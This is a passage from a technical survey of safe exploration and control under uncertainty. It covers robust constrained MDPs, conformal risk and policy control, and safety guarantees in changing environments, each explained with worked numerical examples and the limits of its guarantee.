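Ma and colleagues' algorithm, RRPO, uses no Lagrange multipliers. It evaluates the current policy in the worst case. If the policy breaks a constraint by more than a tolerance, RRPO updates the policy to reduce that violation, and otherwise it updates the policy to increase the reward. After T iterations, the error is of order 1/√T plus a term proportional to the diameter of the ambiguity set, and the permitted constraint violation includes a similar term. More computation can't remove the diameter terms, so including more distributions weakens the guarantee that the final policy meets its constraint. The first version of the paper omitted this dependence, and Ma and colleagues corrected it after discussion in peer review.

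In *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) instead minimise the larger of the scaled-down task objective and the worst constraint violation. If the designer knows the margin by which the best policy can satisfy every constraint, the algorithm finds a policy that violates none of them and performs within a chosen distance of the best. Halving that distance takes about four times as many iterations. If the designer doesn't know the margin, the proof allows a small violation, and halving the distance takes about 16 times as many iterations. On four test problems, the algorithm ran two to six times as fast as an earlier method that used binary search.

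Both papers assume a procedure that can accurately calculate a policy's worst-case performance. For a total variation ball, that requires knowing what happens in states the agent may never visit, which is the difficulty Lu and colleagues identified. Both algorithms also pass through policies that break the constraints before reaching one that satisfies them, so they are suitable for training in a simulator but don't make exploration safe on a real machine.

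### Carrying the set forward in time

A planner can't check for collisions until the ambiguity set for current disturbances is converted into one for the system's future states. Figueiredo and colleagues do this for nonlinear systems whose dynamics are known but whose starting state and noise have unknown distributions. The Wasserstein radius can grow by up to a factor of L per step, as a learned model's prediction errors can, and the noise adds to it. With L = 1.2, a radius of 0.01 can grow to 0.38 after twenty steps, even without the noise.

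Their planner therefore relearns the ambiguity set from time to time. It builds a tree of possible paths and carries the ambiguity set along each branch using this rule, which takes little computation. At selected points, it simulates the whole path to that point with the original samples, learns a new ambiguity set from the simulated states, and starts a new tree there. The new radius depends on how many simulated states there are and how widely they are spread, so it can be much smaller than the worst-case rule allows.

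At a chosen confidence level, any plan the algorithm returns keeps the probability of hitting an obstacle below ε at each step and reaches the target with high probability. Because this limit is per step, the risk over a 50-step plan can be up to 50ε. The algorithm may fail to find a plan. Figueiredo and colleagues prove that it eventually finds one if a sufficiently robust plan exists, the noise is sub-Gaussian, and the algorithm can run for an unlimited number of stages with ever larger samples.

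### Enforcing a radius through control

A controller can push the real system back towards the model, instead of estimating how far the two might differ. *L1-DRAC* (Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan, 2025) does this without needing an ambiguity set in advance or samples from the real distribution. The controller predicts the system's state while the system runs and, at short intervals, uses the difference between the predicted and real states to estimate the unknown forces acting on the system. It then applies a smoothed command to cancel them. The aim is to keep the distribution of the real state within a Wasserstein radius of the model's distribution at every moment. Engineers can calculate this radius before the system runs and can influence it through the controller's settings.

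Suppose the model never comes within 1 m of an obstacle, and the controller keeps the root-mean-square version of the Wasserstein distance below 0.1 m. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that the real system has drifted 1 m or more from the model at a given moment is at most (0.1/1)², or 1%.

Instead of data, the method needs known upper limits on how strong the unknown forces can be and how fast they can change with the state. The model must also be contracting, which means that two copies started in different states approach each other at a known rate. The contraction must be strong enough to outweigh forces in directions that the actuators don't reach, because commands can't cancel them. Engineers can derive these force limits from physics for some machines, but a limit that is too low invalidates the radius, much as an L that is too small invalidates LoSBO's guarantee.

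The 1% applies to each moment separately. Gahlawat and colleagues distinguish their sets, which describe the state at one time, from a set of distributions over whole paths. A flight in continuous time contains infinitely many moments, so adding up their risks with Boole's inequality gives no useful limit on the chance of a collision during the flight.

### Errors outside the set

If the real distribution lies slightly outside the ball, the risk usually rises only slightly. A policy with a 3% risk under the estimate is guaranteed a risk of at most 5% at a total variation radius of 0.02. If the real distribution is 0.03 away, the risk is at most 6%. In the example with 100 gusts, suppose the sixth most dangerous gust was 1.6 m/s short of causing a crash. If the real distance is 0.05 instead of 0.04, the risk could be as high as about 5.6%. With the strict distance in Cherenson and colleagues'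 filter, the increase is also small. It is at most 0.1 percentage points if all but one disturbance sequence in a thousand fits the assumption.

These calculations help only if the user knows how far outside the ball the real distribution is. Fresh samples can show that a radius is much too small, but confirming that it is large enough is harder, and in high dimensions it takes about as much data as deriving the radius.

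A larger radius also can't account for a kind of uncertainty that the set leaves out. A ball of gust distributions includes distributions with stronger or more frequent gusts, but none of them covers motor failure. To allow for it, the designer has to add motor faults to the uncertain quantities before choosing a radius.

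## When the agent's own learning changes the data

An ambiguity set needs a radius, and users rarely have good evidence for one. Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out in a 2005 book, takes its safety margin directly from past errors, without a kernel, slope limit or noise model. Its main assumption is that the past cases and the next one are exchangeable, meaning they are equally likely to have arrived in any order. This holds for independent draws from a single distribution but usually fails for an agent's experiences before and after a policy update.

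### Margins from ranked errors

Suppose a car predicts where pedestrians will walk, and its engineers have recorded how far off the prediction was for 99 pedestrians. They want a radius that will contain the next pedestrian's error with probability 90%. They sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest. If all 100 errors are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. With N recorded errors and a tolerated risk of ε, the radius is the error with rank

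k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

At ε = 0.1, k exceeds N when there are fewer than nine records, and the only valid radius is infinite. A poor predictor makes the radius large but doesn't invalidate the guarantee. The 90% is an average over both the recorded pedestrians and the next one.

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024, extends this from misses to other losses. Take a program that marks possible tumours on scans, where the loss is the share of a scan's tumours that it misses. A more sensitive setting can only lower this loss or leave it unchanged. The user picks the least sensitive setting for which

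(ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

Here ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the losses on n past scans, and the extra 1 is the worst possible loss on the next scan. With 99 scans and ε = 0.1, the past losses can total at most 9. The proof requires the losses on all scans to move in the same direction when the setting changes.

### How an update spoils the calibration

A delivery robot might take a shortcut through a car park on 10% of its trips and a footpath on the rest. If 20% of the shortcut trips and none of the footpath trips involve a violation, the overall violation rate is 2%. An update that makes the robot take the shortcut on half of its trips raises the rate to 10%, and a margin calibrated on the old trips no longer holds.

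The agent can correct for this kind of feedback shift by reweighting. If π₀ is the old policy, π the new one and x the situation, or context, in which the agent chooses an action a, then

E[ℓ under π] = E[ (π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)) · ℓ under π₀ ]

Each old shortcut trip counts 0.5/0.1 = 5 times. For 1,000 old trips with 20 violations, the estimate is 20 × 5/1,000, or 10%. The calculation requires only how often each policy takes the shortcut, so the robot doesn't need a measure of the shortcut's danger in advance. It can compute those frequencies exactly, since both policies are its own.

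A second difficulty arises when the agent uses such estimates to choose among policies. Suppose an engineer wants a violation rate of at most 5% and has 20 candidates, all with a true rate of 10%. In 100 trials, each candidate has about a 6% chance of causing five violations or fewer. If the engineer tests all 20 independently, there is about a 70% chance that at least one will have five or fewer and look safe. This can happen even when each estimate is unbiased, because choosing a policy that looks safe favours policies whose risk the data happen to understate. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) points out this bias in the natural procedure of estimating every candidate's risk and deploying the boldest one that still looks safe.

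A conformal margin can cause the failure it was meant to prevent. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) constructs an extreme case with an object that must not fall below position zero. In the learned model, a command u moves the object at velocity u. The object actually moves at −(1 + x)u, where x is its position, so a positive command pushes it towards danger. The old controller always commands −0.3, which moves the object away from zero, so every run is safe. In 90% of these runs, the model's error never exceeds 1.34.

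An engineer now builds this margin into a new controller. To guard against an error of 1.34, the controller gives strong positive commands. In every run, these drive the object below zero and the error exceeds 1.34, so a margin that covered 90% of the old runs covers none of the new ones. An engineer who looked at the old runs would have seen the object moving the wrong way, but the conformal calculation uses only the size of the error.

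### Conformal Policy Control

Prinster and colleagues (ICML 2026) choose a policy and calibrate its risk in a single step. Their method starts with a safe policy π₀, whose true risk is at most ε. The agent runs π₀ and records each context, action and loss. It trains a new policy π on some of the records, by any method, and sets the rest aside for calibration.

The agent then limits how far it may depart from the safe policy. For a cap κ, the capped policy is

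π_κ(a | x) = min( π(a | x), κ · π₀(a | x) ) / ψ

where the normaliser ψ makes the probabilities add up to 1. When κ is very small, the capped policy is the same as the safe one, and when κ is very large it is the same as the new one. With κ = 3, the robot may give the shortcut a probability of at most 30%, while the footpath keeps its 50%. These add up to 0.8, so ψ = 0.8, and the final probabilities are 37.5% and 62.5%.

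This already gives a crude bound on the risk. No action becomes more than κ/ψ times as likely as it was under the safe policy, so the violation rate can't grow by more than that factor:

3 × 2% / 0.8 = 7.5%

The robot's actual rate is 37.5% × 20%, which is also 7.5%, because all its violations happen on the shortcut. If they all happened on the footpath instead, the bound would be the same, but the actual rate would drop to about 1.4%. Calibration can distinguish these cases because the records include which actions led to violations.

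For each value of κ, the agent gives every calibration record the weight wᵢ = π_κ(aᵢ | xᵢ)/π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ) and checks whether

( Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + w_max ) / ( Σᵢ wᵢ + w_max ) ≤ ε

w_max is the largest weight the next action could have, and the formula assigns that action the worst possible loss, 1. Suppose the robot's owner tolerates a violation rate of 8% and has 1,000 calibration trips with 20 violations. The left-hand side is 7.8% at κ = 3, which passes, and 9.3% at κ = 4, which fails. With only 100 trips and two violations, κ = 3 would also fail, at 10.8%. The owner also has to tolerate slightly more than the safe policy's own rate, since even that policy scores 2.1% on the 1,000 trips.

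The agent tries the values of κ from the most cautious to the least and stops at the first failure. Ordinary conformal risk control can search in the other direction because a safer setting never increases the loss. Here the estimated risk can rise and fall as κ grows, so a less cautious policy might pass by luck after more cautious ones have failed.

The agent chooses each action by rejection sampling. It draws an action from the new policy, accepts it with probability min(1, κ · π₀(a | x)/π(a | x)), and otherwise draws again. The robot always accepts the footpath and accepts the shortcut 60% of the time, which produces exactly the capped policy. This happens before the robot moves, so a rejected action uses only computing time. The agent also doesn't need to know ψ, which helps when an action is a long text or a molecule and there are too many possibilities to add up. Rejection sampling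 can make use of a policy that would be unsafe on its own, whereas older methods known as Seldonian algorithms can only certify a policy as safe or decline to return one.

In later rounds, the agent may measure its departure from the previous round's capped policy instead of the original safe one. A cap of 3 in each of five rounds could then make an action 243 times as likely as it was at the start, before normalising. But an action the safe policy never takes still has zero probability under any cap, so the safe policy must give some probability to every action the agent might later take.

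### Tolerated risk plus instability

The theorem covers the expected loss of the policy that the agent actually deploys:

E[ℓ] ≤ ε + max(ε, 1 − ε) · s

Here s measures the procedure's instability by bounding the average relative change in the chosen κ when one data point replaces another. This term is needed because the agent uses the same data to choose κ and to estimate the risk. If replacing one point typically moves κ from 3 to 3.03, s is 0.01, and a tolerance of 8% becomes a bound of 8.9%. If it moves κ from 3 to 4, the bound is almost 39%. The theorem doesn't give a value for s. A user can estimate s by leaving out records one at a time and seeing how much κ changes, but this doesn't establish a bound.

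Proofs of this kind usually require some quantity to change smoothly. SafeOpt needs limits on an unknown safety function, which users have trouble supplying. Conformal Policy Control requires only the agent's policy to change smoothly. The formula for the cap ensures this, because raising κ by 1% changes the probability of any action by at most 1%.

The guarantee is an average over contexts and calibration data, so it doesn't show that a particular deployed policy or a particular action is safe. It holds only if the contexts keep coming from the same distribution and the agent can calculate the probabilities that its policies give to actions.

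After the first round, the records come from several policies, each of which depended on earlier records. To account for this, the theorem requires weights that sum the probabilities of every order in which the records could have arrived. Twenty records have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. The algorithm instead treats all the records as independent draws from a mixture of the past policies and estimates w_max from a sample of actions, but the theorem doesn't cover these approximations.

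### From medical answers to molecules

Prinster and colleagues first tested the search from safest to boldest without any policy update. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions, which another language model had split into separate claims. A filter kept the claims whose confidence score was above a threshold, and the loss was the share of kept claims that were false. A stricter threshold can increase this share. If one of ten kept claims is false and the stricter threshold removes five true ones, the share rises from 10% to 20%. For targets from 0.5% to 10%, the method kept the average share at or below the target and retained at least as many true claims as two alternatives. The theorem for this version requires the loss to change smoothly with the threshold, which isn't strictly true here because the share jumps whenever the threshold passes a claim's score.

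In the second experiment, a model chose which data to learn from. It started with 48 records and added ten more, one at a time, preferring those it was least certain about. The three data sets concerned a robot arm, the noise of an aerofoil and medical spending. The team labelled some records, mostly unusual ones, as infeasible and set a target of at most 20% infeasible choices. The method met the target while the model's predictions improved, in some cases more than they did without the constraint. The team had given infeasible records noisier measurements, so avoiding them could itself improve the predictions.

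The third experiment imitated the design of biological molecules. A language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and a sequence was infeasible if it contained forbidden pairs. Over 20 rounds, the team trained the model to prefer sequences with higher scores. Without control, the share of infeasible proposals rose to over 80%. Control let the user set this share through ε, and the scores still improved. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better final results than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer evaluations. A tolerance of 60% is reasonable when a violation only wastes an evaluation, but it would be too high if violations injured people.

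### A guarantee for each deployed policy

In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (November 2026), Guo, Prinster and colleagues aim for a stronger guarantee, that the risk of the policy deployed in each round exceeds ε with probability at most δ. They also replace the earlier method's approximate weights, whose relation to the exact weights had not been analyzed theoretically.

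The new weights come from a table with a row for each round's policy and a column for each record. Each entry is the probability that the row's policy assigns to the action in the column's record. The algorithm rescales the rows and columns in turn until every row and every column adds up to 1, because each record belongs to one round and each round has one record. The last row then contains the candidate policy's weights.

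The approximation can make the weights too even, as a case with two policies and two records shows. Suppose the first policy gives the two recorded actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and the second gives them 0.3 and 0.9. The exact weight of the second record under the second policy is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.09), or 90%, but rescaling the table gives 0.9/1.2, or 75%. Guo and colleagues report that the error was small in their own tests.

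To deal with selection bias, the algorithm adds the same safety margin to every candidate's estimated risk. With probability 1 − δ, this margin must be at least as large as the worst underestimate of risk among all the candidates. To estimate it, the algorithm multiplies each record's contribution to the error by a random number from a normal distribution, adds up the results for each candidate, and notes the largest total. It repeats this many times and sets the margin at the value that a fraction 1 − δ of these largest totals stay below. If the margin is 3% and the tolerance is 10%, a candidate passes with an estimated risk of up to 7%. The agent may deploy any candidate that passes, including the boldest, because the margin already allows for the choice. If none passes, it uses a safe fallback.

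The team tested the method on four tasks.

| Task | Risk | ε | δ | Did learning affect the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | Share of cancers missed | 0.04 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Stock investment | Chance of picking the worst investment | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Safety questions | Error rate among answered questions | 0.1 | 0.2 | No, the sequence of models was fixed |
| Medical claims | Share of kept claims that are false | Several values | 0.2 | No, there was no policy update |

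The method reached the required confidence on all four tasks, and on the first three it had the lowest risk of the methods compared. On the medical claims, the generalised risk control of Prinster and colleagues was less cautious but didn't reach the required confidence. An older method with a high-probability guarantee for independent data did reach it, but was much more cautious. Only the first two tasks test the method against feedback shift, and both are small compared with training a language model or a robot.

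The guarantee is asymptotic. As the number of rounds grows without limit, the chance of deploying a policy that is too risky is at most δ. The theorem gives no bound on how many rounds this takes, so there is no assurance for the early rounds, when the agent has the least data. The proof also assumes that the list of candidates is fixed and finite, that policies stabilize over time, and that every action has a minimum probability. The last condition excludes any policy that avoids a dangerous action altogether. Even in the limit, δ bounds the risk in each round separately, so the risk accumulates over rounds.

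### When other people and machines react

Likelihood ratios correct for how often the agent takes each action. They don't help a planner that computes a single path for a car, because no old trip followed the new path. Pedestrians may also respond to the new path in ways that the old data don't show. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by assuming a limit on how strongly others can react.

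In one method, a car stays outside a tube around a pedestrian's predicted path. The car drives the same plan many times, measures how far the pedestrian strays from the prediction, and uses those errors to calculate a conformal radius for the tube. That radius is valid only for the current plan. A smaller tube would allow a more direct plan, which might change how the pedestrian walks. The next radius therefore has to cover the measured error plus the largest shift that changing the plan could cause.

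Suppose the current radius is 2 m, the measured error is 0.8 m, and changing the radius by 1 m can shift the pedestrian's path by at most 0.5 m. A radius of 1.2 m is large enough, since 0.8 + 0.5 × (2 − 1.2) = 1.2. A radius of 0.8 m, the measured error alone, would leave no room for the pedestrian's reaction to the change.

The guarantee for the next plan is data-specific and has both an ε and a δ. For 1,000 runs, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the method uses the 939th smallest error, while ordinary conformal prediction would use the 901st. The 5% from δ applies to each update, so it adds up as the planner keeps learning.

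In a simulation with one car and one pedestrian, the radius shrank and settled at about 0.78, and the pedestrian stayed inside the tube at least as often as required. When the planner recalibrated without allowing for reactions, the share of runs in which the pedestrian stayed inside fell almost to zero in the early episodes and recovered once the plan stopped changing much.

A second simulation, with six quadcopters, provides less evidence about safety. All four methods tested avoided every collision because the other quadcopters had learned to keep out of the way. The robust method reduced its radius from 8 m to about 1 m and made better progress towards the goal. The team assumed that a 1 m change in radius could shift the others' paths by up to 0.6 m. The proof that the radius settles requires this shift to be less than a third of a metre, so it didn't apply here, although the radius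 settled anyway.

The limit on reactions comes from Lipschitz constants for how the car and the pedestrian move. Engineers can work out how sharply a car responds to its controls, but a pedestrian who is about to cross may step back if the car's speed changes slightly. The first radius must also be safe before any measurements are taken.

The 2026 paper by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues applies the same approach to controllers that use learned dynamics, such as the one that drove the object below zero. The calculated limit on the shift grows exponentially with the length of a run, so for long runs it can be much higher than the actual shift. Users can estimate the limit from data instead, but the chance that the estimate is too low then adds to δ.

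*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) adapts to other agents' reactions without adding a margin for them. The planner collects new data under its current policy, recalculates its safety distances, and repeats the process until the distances stop changing. At that point, the other agents are reacting to the same policy that produced the data, so the conformal guarantee applies. In simulations with two and three agents, the method improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. The guarantee covers only the final policy, because in each earlier round the safety distances come from behaviour that the planner's latest update may already have changed.

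The process is certain to settle only if reactions get weaker from round to round. If changing the safety distance by 1 m changes the next calculated distance by at most 0.5 m, the differences at least halve each round and shrink to about a thousandth or less after ten rounds. If this factor is above 1 instead of 0.5, the distances may never settle. Binny and Dixit split the factor into two parts: how much the others' behaviour changes when the distance changes, and how much the conformal distance changes when their behaviour does. They argue that the second part is at most 1 under mild assumptions. But the conformal distance is a percentile of prediction errors, and a small change in the errors can make it jump. If 90% of errors are 0.1 m and 10% are 3 m, the 90% distance is 0.1 m, and it becomes 3 m if the share of large errors rises to 10.1%.

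## When the environment changes over time

A drone's propellers wear out and the winds change with the seasons, whatever policy the drone follows. Researchers call such changes, which the agent didn't cause, nonstationarity. The reweighting that corrects for feedback shift doesn't help here, because it uses only the probabilities of the agent's actions, which contain no information about the wind.

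Gradual drift, such as wear, changes the safety of each setting a little at a time. A sudden change, such as a cracked propeller, can make a safe setting unsafe from one flight to the next. Contexts can also recur, as when a drone alternates between carrying a parcel and flying empty, which makes old data useful again.

### Certificates that expire

SafeOpt never removes a setting from its safe list, which makes sense only if the safety function g stays the same. Suppose a measurement shows that a setting clears its threshold by at least 1.0, but g can fall by up to 0.01 per step. After n steps, the guaranteed margin is 1.0 − 0.01n. With a Lipschitz constant of L = 2, the measurement certifies every setting within 0.5 at first, within 0.25 after 50 steps, and nothing beyond 100 steps.

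The agent can renew a certificate by measuring again, but each renewal takes a trial. If it makes one trial per step and each certificate lasts 100 steps, it can keep at most 100 separate certificates valid. If the drift rises from 0.01 to 0.1 per step, each certificate lasts only ten steps, so the agent can keep at most ten valid. Drift also makes noise harder to average out. Twenty measurements of one setting take twenty steps, during which its safety may fall by 0.2 even at the slower drift.

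Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, build this ageing into SafeOpt. Their algorithm, TVSafeOpt, needs a bound Lₜ on how much the safety of any setting can change in step t. At each step it widens the old error bars by the drift bound and combines them with the predictions of a Gaussian process whose kernel includes time. A setting a′ is on the new list only if some setting a on the previous list satisfies

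ℓ(a) − L · d(a, a′) − Lₜ ≥ h

Settings already on the list have to pass this test again, so the list can shrink. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting on the list is safe at every step of the run. It keeps SafeOpt's main assumptions, including the norm bound B, which now applies to a function of both setting and time. The user also has to supply the drift bound.

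If the list becomes empty, the algorithm stops. This can happen because no setting is safe any more or because the bounds have become too cautious. The theorem gives no safe action for a machine that can't be switched off.

Over long runs, the error bars can also become too wide to certify anything, even if the drift is slow. The multiplier β that sets their width grows with the information that measurements could provide, and in a changing environment that information keeps increasing. Suppose each step can add 0.1 units of information, the noise parameter R is 0.1 and δ is 0.01. The noise term in β is then about 1.5 after 1,000 steps and 14 after 100,000.

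Li and colleagues prove that TVSafeOpt finds a near-best setting, but only for periods when the environment has stopped changing. They also report that it kept to the safety limits as conditions changed in tests on synthetic functions and a simulated gas compressor station.

An agent that moves around also needs somewhere safe to go next. Wachi, Kajino and Munawar (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety*, consider a rover near the Moon's poles, where the sunlight it needs for power and vision moves across the ground. Places that were safe a moment ago may not be safe to return to. The rover should enter a place only if it can then reach one that will be safe at the next step, but it doesn't yet have the data to identify those places. The algorithm therefore subtracts two steps of drift, instead of one, from its latest lower bounds on safety. If a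 place's lower bound is 0.5 above the threshold and can fall by 0.2 per step, the place counts as safe two steps ahead but not three. This makes the rover less likely to get stranded but doesn't rule it out.

### Changes without warning

Wachi, Kajino and Munawar exclude hazards that appear suddenly between one step and the next. Some exclusion of this kind is unavoidable, for the same reason as in the Heaven or Hell problem. If two environments are identical until step 500, when the setting in use becomes unsafe in only one of them, the agent can't know from its data whether to stop using that setting. Guaranteeing safety at every moment therefore requires either a known limit on how far safety can fall between measurements or a fallback that no possible change can make unsafe. Past data can't establish that limit, because a propeller that has lasted 10,000 flights can still crack on the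 next one.

Recurring contexts are easier to handle if the agent can recognise them in advance. Li and colleagues describe earlier versions of SafeOpt that treat each context as a separate problem with its own safe seed. Such an agent has to meet each context often to find good settings. With ten equally common contexts, each gets only a tenth of the trials. If the agent recognises a context only after a violation, its stored certificate for that context cannot prevent the violation.

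### A limit on the long-run rate

An agent can make a weaker promise that survives any kind of change, which is to keep violations rare in the long run. Online conformal prediction does this without assuming exchangeability. It adjusts a caution level c after every round:

cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + η(vₜ − ε)

Here vₜ is 1 if round t had a violation and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With η = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, a violation raises the level by 0.0495 and a safe round lowers it by 0.0005, so 99 safe rounds cancel one violation.

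Adding up the updates over T rounds cancels all the levels in between:

final level − starting level = η · (number of violations − εT)

Dividing by ηT gives

violation rate − ε = (final level − starting level) / (ηT)

The violation rate can therefore be far above ε only if the caution level has risen a lot. When the level is 1 or more, the agent uses only actions known to be safe, so the level can only fall. A violation when the level is just under 1 can raise it to at most 1.05. If the level started at 0, the violation rate exceeds ε by at most 1.05/(0.05 × 1,000) = 0.021 after 1,000 rounds, and by at most 0.21 after 100. In both cases, this allows up to 21 violations on top of the εT that the user accepted.

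A larger η reduces the excess but makes the agent less steady. With η = 1, the excess is at most two violations, but two violations in a row at the start would limit the agent to its safest actions for 99 rounds.

The argument uses only arithmetic, so it requires no model of the environment and has no δ. It would hold even if an adversary chose every change, but it depends on two premises.

- The agent observes every violation before the next round. If reports arrive ten rounds late, up to ten more violations can occur before it becomes fully cautious. If a sensor misses half the violations, the true rate can be about twice ε.
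- Full caution is safe, and stays safe through every change. A drone that lands when it is fully cautious needs a safe place to land in all conditions.

Even when both premises hold, violations may come in bursts. After 10,000 safe rounds at ε = 0.01, a level that started at 0 has fallen to −5. If the environment then changes suddenly, the agent can have 122 violations in a row before the level reaches 1. Its overall violation rate would then be 1.2%, which is within the bound. A designer can stop the level from falling below 0, which preserves the bound and limits such a burst to 21 violations.

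A burst of 21 bad film recommendations is a nuisance that many good ones can make up for. But a limit on the long-run rate of violations does not protect against irreversible harm, because the first violation may destroy the drone or kill someone.

### Safe optimisation when the model is wrong

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) uses the caution level to set β, the multiplier that determines the width of SafeOpt's error bars. In its algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, a level of 0.9 gives a β of 1.64 and a level of 0.99 gives 2.58. At 1 or above, β is infinite and the agent is limited to the safe seed. At 0 or below, β is zero and the agent relies on the model's predictions without any margin.

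The algorithm aims for a violation rate below ε, so that the actual rate is at most ε by the end of a run of planned length. With η = 2, a starting level of 0 and ε = 0.3, it aims for about 0.28 over 50 trials. The theorem is stated for every ε above zero, but the proof works only if this lowered target isn't negative. With the same η and starting level, that rules out any ε below 0.03 in a run of 50 trials, where a single violation makes the rate 0.02.

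The limit on the violation rate holds even if the kernel or norm bound is wrong, because its proof doesn't assume that the Gaussian process is right. SafeOpt's guarantee is stronger, but either error can invalidate it. The proof of the violation-rate limit also allows g to change over time, as long as the seed stays safe, although Zhang and colleagues tested only fixed functions.

In one test, both algorithms used a kernel whose length scale was three times too long. SafeOpt's violation rate was above 30% for much of the 50 trials, while SAFE-BOCP, with ε = 0.3, stayed at or below 30% throughout. SAFE-BOCP also found better settings, reaching 97.5% of the best possible value by trial 20, while SafeOpt levelled off at 94.5%.

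With a correct model, SafeOpt was the better choice for safety. Over 20 trials, it had no violations and reached about 83% of the best value. SAFE-BOCP reached 84.5% with ε = 0.1, which allowed two violations.

If the safety measurements are noisy, the agent can't be sure which trials were violations, so a second version counts every reading below a safety buffer as a violation. For 25 trials, δ = 0.1 and normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the buffer is about 0.26. The guarantee is then that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a fraction ε of the trials are unsafe. The user has to know how likely large measurement errors are, or estimate this from samples of the noise. Low readings from safe settings also count as violations, which can make the agent too cautious but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

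The team tried this version on a simulated chemical reactor, where it chose the temperature and acidity. This version met the requirement at every noise level. SafeOpt met it only when the noise was large, because more noise widened its error bars.

They also recommended 100 films to each of ten users, treating any film that the user rated below 4 out of 5 as unsafe. SAFE-BOCP kept the share of unsafe films within the chosen limit. SafeOpt, with a guessed norm bound of 3, still recommended some unsafe films. Zhang and colleagues also mention drug discovery, where a violation is a compound with side effects. A 10% limit would allow one in ten of the compounds tried on patients to have side effects.

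### Adapting the safety limits

Safe continual reinforcement learning deals with agents that keep updating a whole policy as conditions change. Most of the 2026 work reports experiments, and its theorems depend on accurate forecasts.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) tests a system, LILAC+, on a simulated car that has to merge onto a motorway while traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise vary. The system adjusts the car's minimum gaps to the current and predicted traffic, and widens them further if the traffic seems likely to change faster than the agent can adapt. It also divides the remaining safety budget among the remaining steps, so 10 units left for 100 steps allow at most 0.1 per step, and less if the predicted risk is high. If the policy proposes an action that would break any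 of these limits, the system replaces that action.

Over 30 runs, the average number of violations was 165.1 without limits, 4.76 with fixed limits and 1.55 with adaptive ones. Fixed limits cut violations by 97%, and adapting them cut the remainder by two thirds. The average reward was 178 without limits, 119 with fixed limits and 110 with adaptive ones. But LILAC+ read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, so the experiment didn't test whether a car could recognise them from its sensors.

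The paper proves that each action satisfies the limits if the forecasts are accurate enough, the limits describe safety correctly and a permitted action exists. This result follows almost directly from how the system chooses actions. Making the assumptions true is harder, and the paper warns that abrupt, unfamiliar changes can make the forecasts wrong.

*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) gives a more substantial theorem for traffic contexts that stay fixed within an episode but may change between episodes. The system forecasts the next contexts and draws a conformal region around the forecast. It accepts a plan only if the predicted clearance from other vehicles is large enough for every context in the region. Suppose the region misses the true context with probability 0.01, and each clearance prediction is too high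 with probability 0.001. A plan of ten steps is then safe with probability at least 1 − 0.01 − 10 × 0.001, or 98%. The risks of successive plans add up, so the bound on the total risk reaches 100% after 50 such plans, or 500 steps.

The theorem also assumes that the conformal region contains the true context as often as stated. The usual proof of this requires the contexts to be exchangeable, which they may not be if they change over time. The system recalculates the region from recent episodes to follow slow drift, but the paper doesn't prove that the region then still contains the true context as often as stated.

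In experiments where the context changed after half of all episodes, the safety system reduced the collision rates of two standard learning algorithms from 19.1% to 0.95% and from 16.6% to 0.20%. These results come from three training runs per algorithm, each with a different random seed. A further test compared simpler versions, with the context changing after 30% of episodes.

| Version | Collision rate |
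|---|---|
| No safety system | 17.52% |
| Fixed limits | 6.72% |
| Limits adapted to the current context | 2.74% |
| Forecasts without a conformal region | 2.03% |
| Full system | 0.21% |

Forecasting alone added little to adapting to the current context. Most of the remaining improvement came from allowing for errors in the forecast.

The paper also reports that the system reduced collisions on three road layouts it hadn't trained on. The motorway figures in its summary of these results, 11.76% and 0.34%, exactly match the averages of the detailed merging results, so the motorway and merging rows are probably swapped. If so, the collision rate on the unfamiliar motorway with the safety system was 1.88%, not 0.34%.

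### When change outpaces learning

An agent that can adapt to new conditions may still cause harm before it does. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes a system that predicts how far a learned summary of the traffic will shift and compares this with the sizes of shift the agent recovered from in training. If the predicted shift exceeds a threshold, the system tightens the safety limits and penalises risky actions during learning.

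The threshold is a percentile of the sizes of shifts that the agent recovered from, which can be misleading because it leaves out the failures. Suppose the agent recovers from 90 of 100 shifts of size 1 and from 10 of 100 shifts of size 3. The 95th percentile of the successful cases is 3, so the system would treat shifts of size 3 as manageable, although the agent failed to recover from 90% of them. A lower percentile would be more cautious, but the recovery rate at each size is a more direct measure.

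Over ten seeds, the full system lowered the violation rate from 6.9% to 4.4% in the 1,000 steps after the environment changed. In the worst stretch of 1,000 steps, it lowered the rate from 8.4% to 5.4%, while a version that only replaced unsafe actions lowered it to 3.4%. The paper reports that violations came in bursts.

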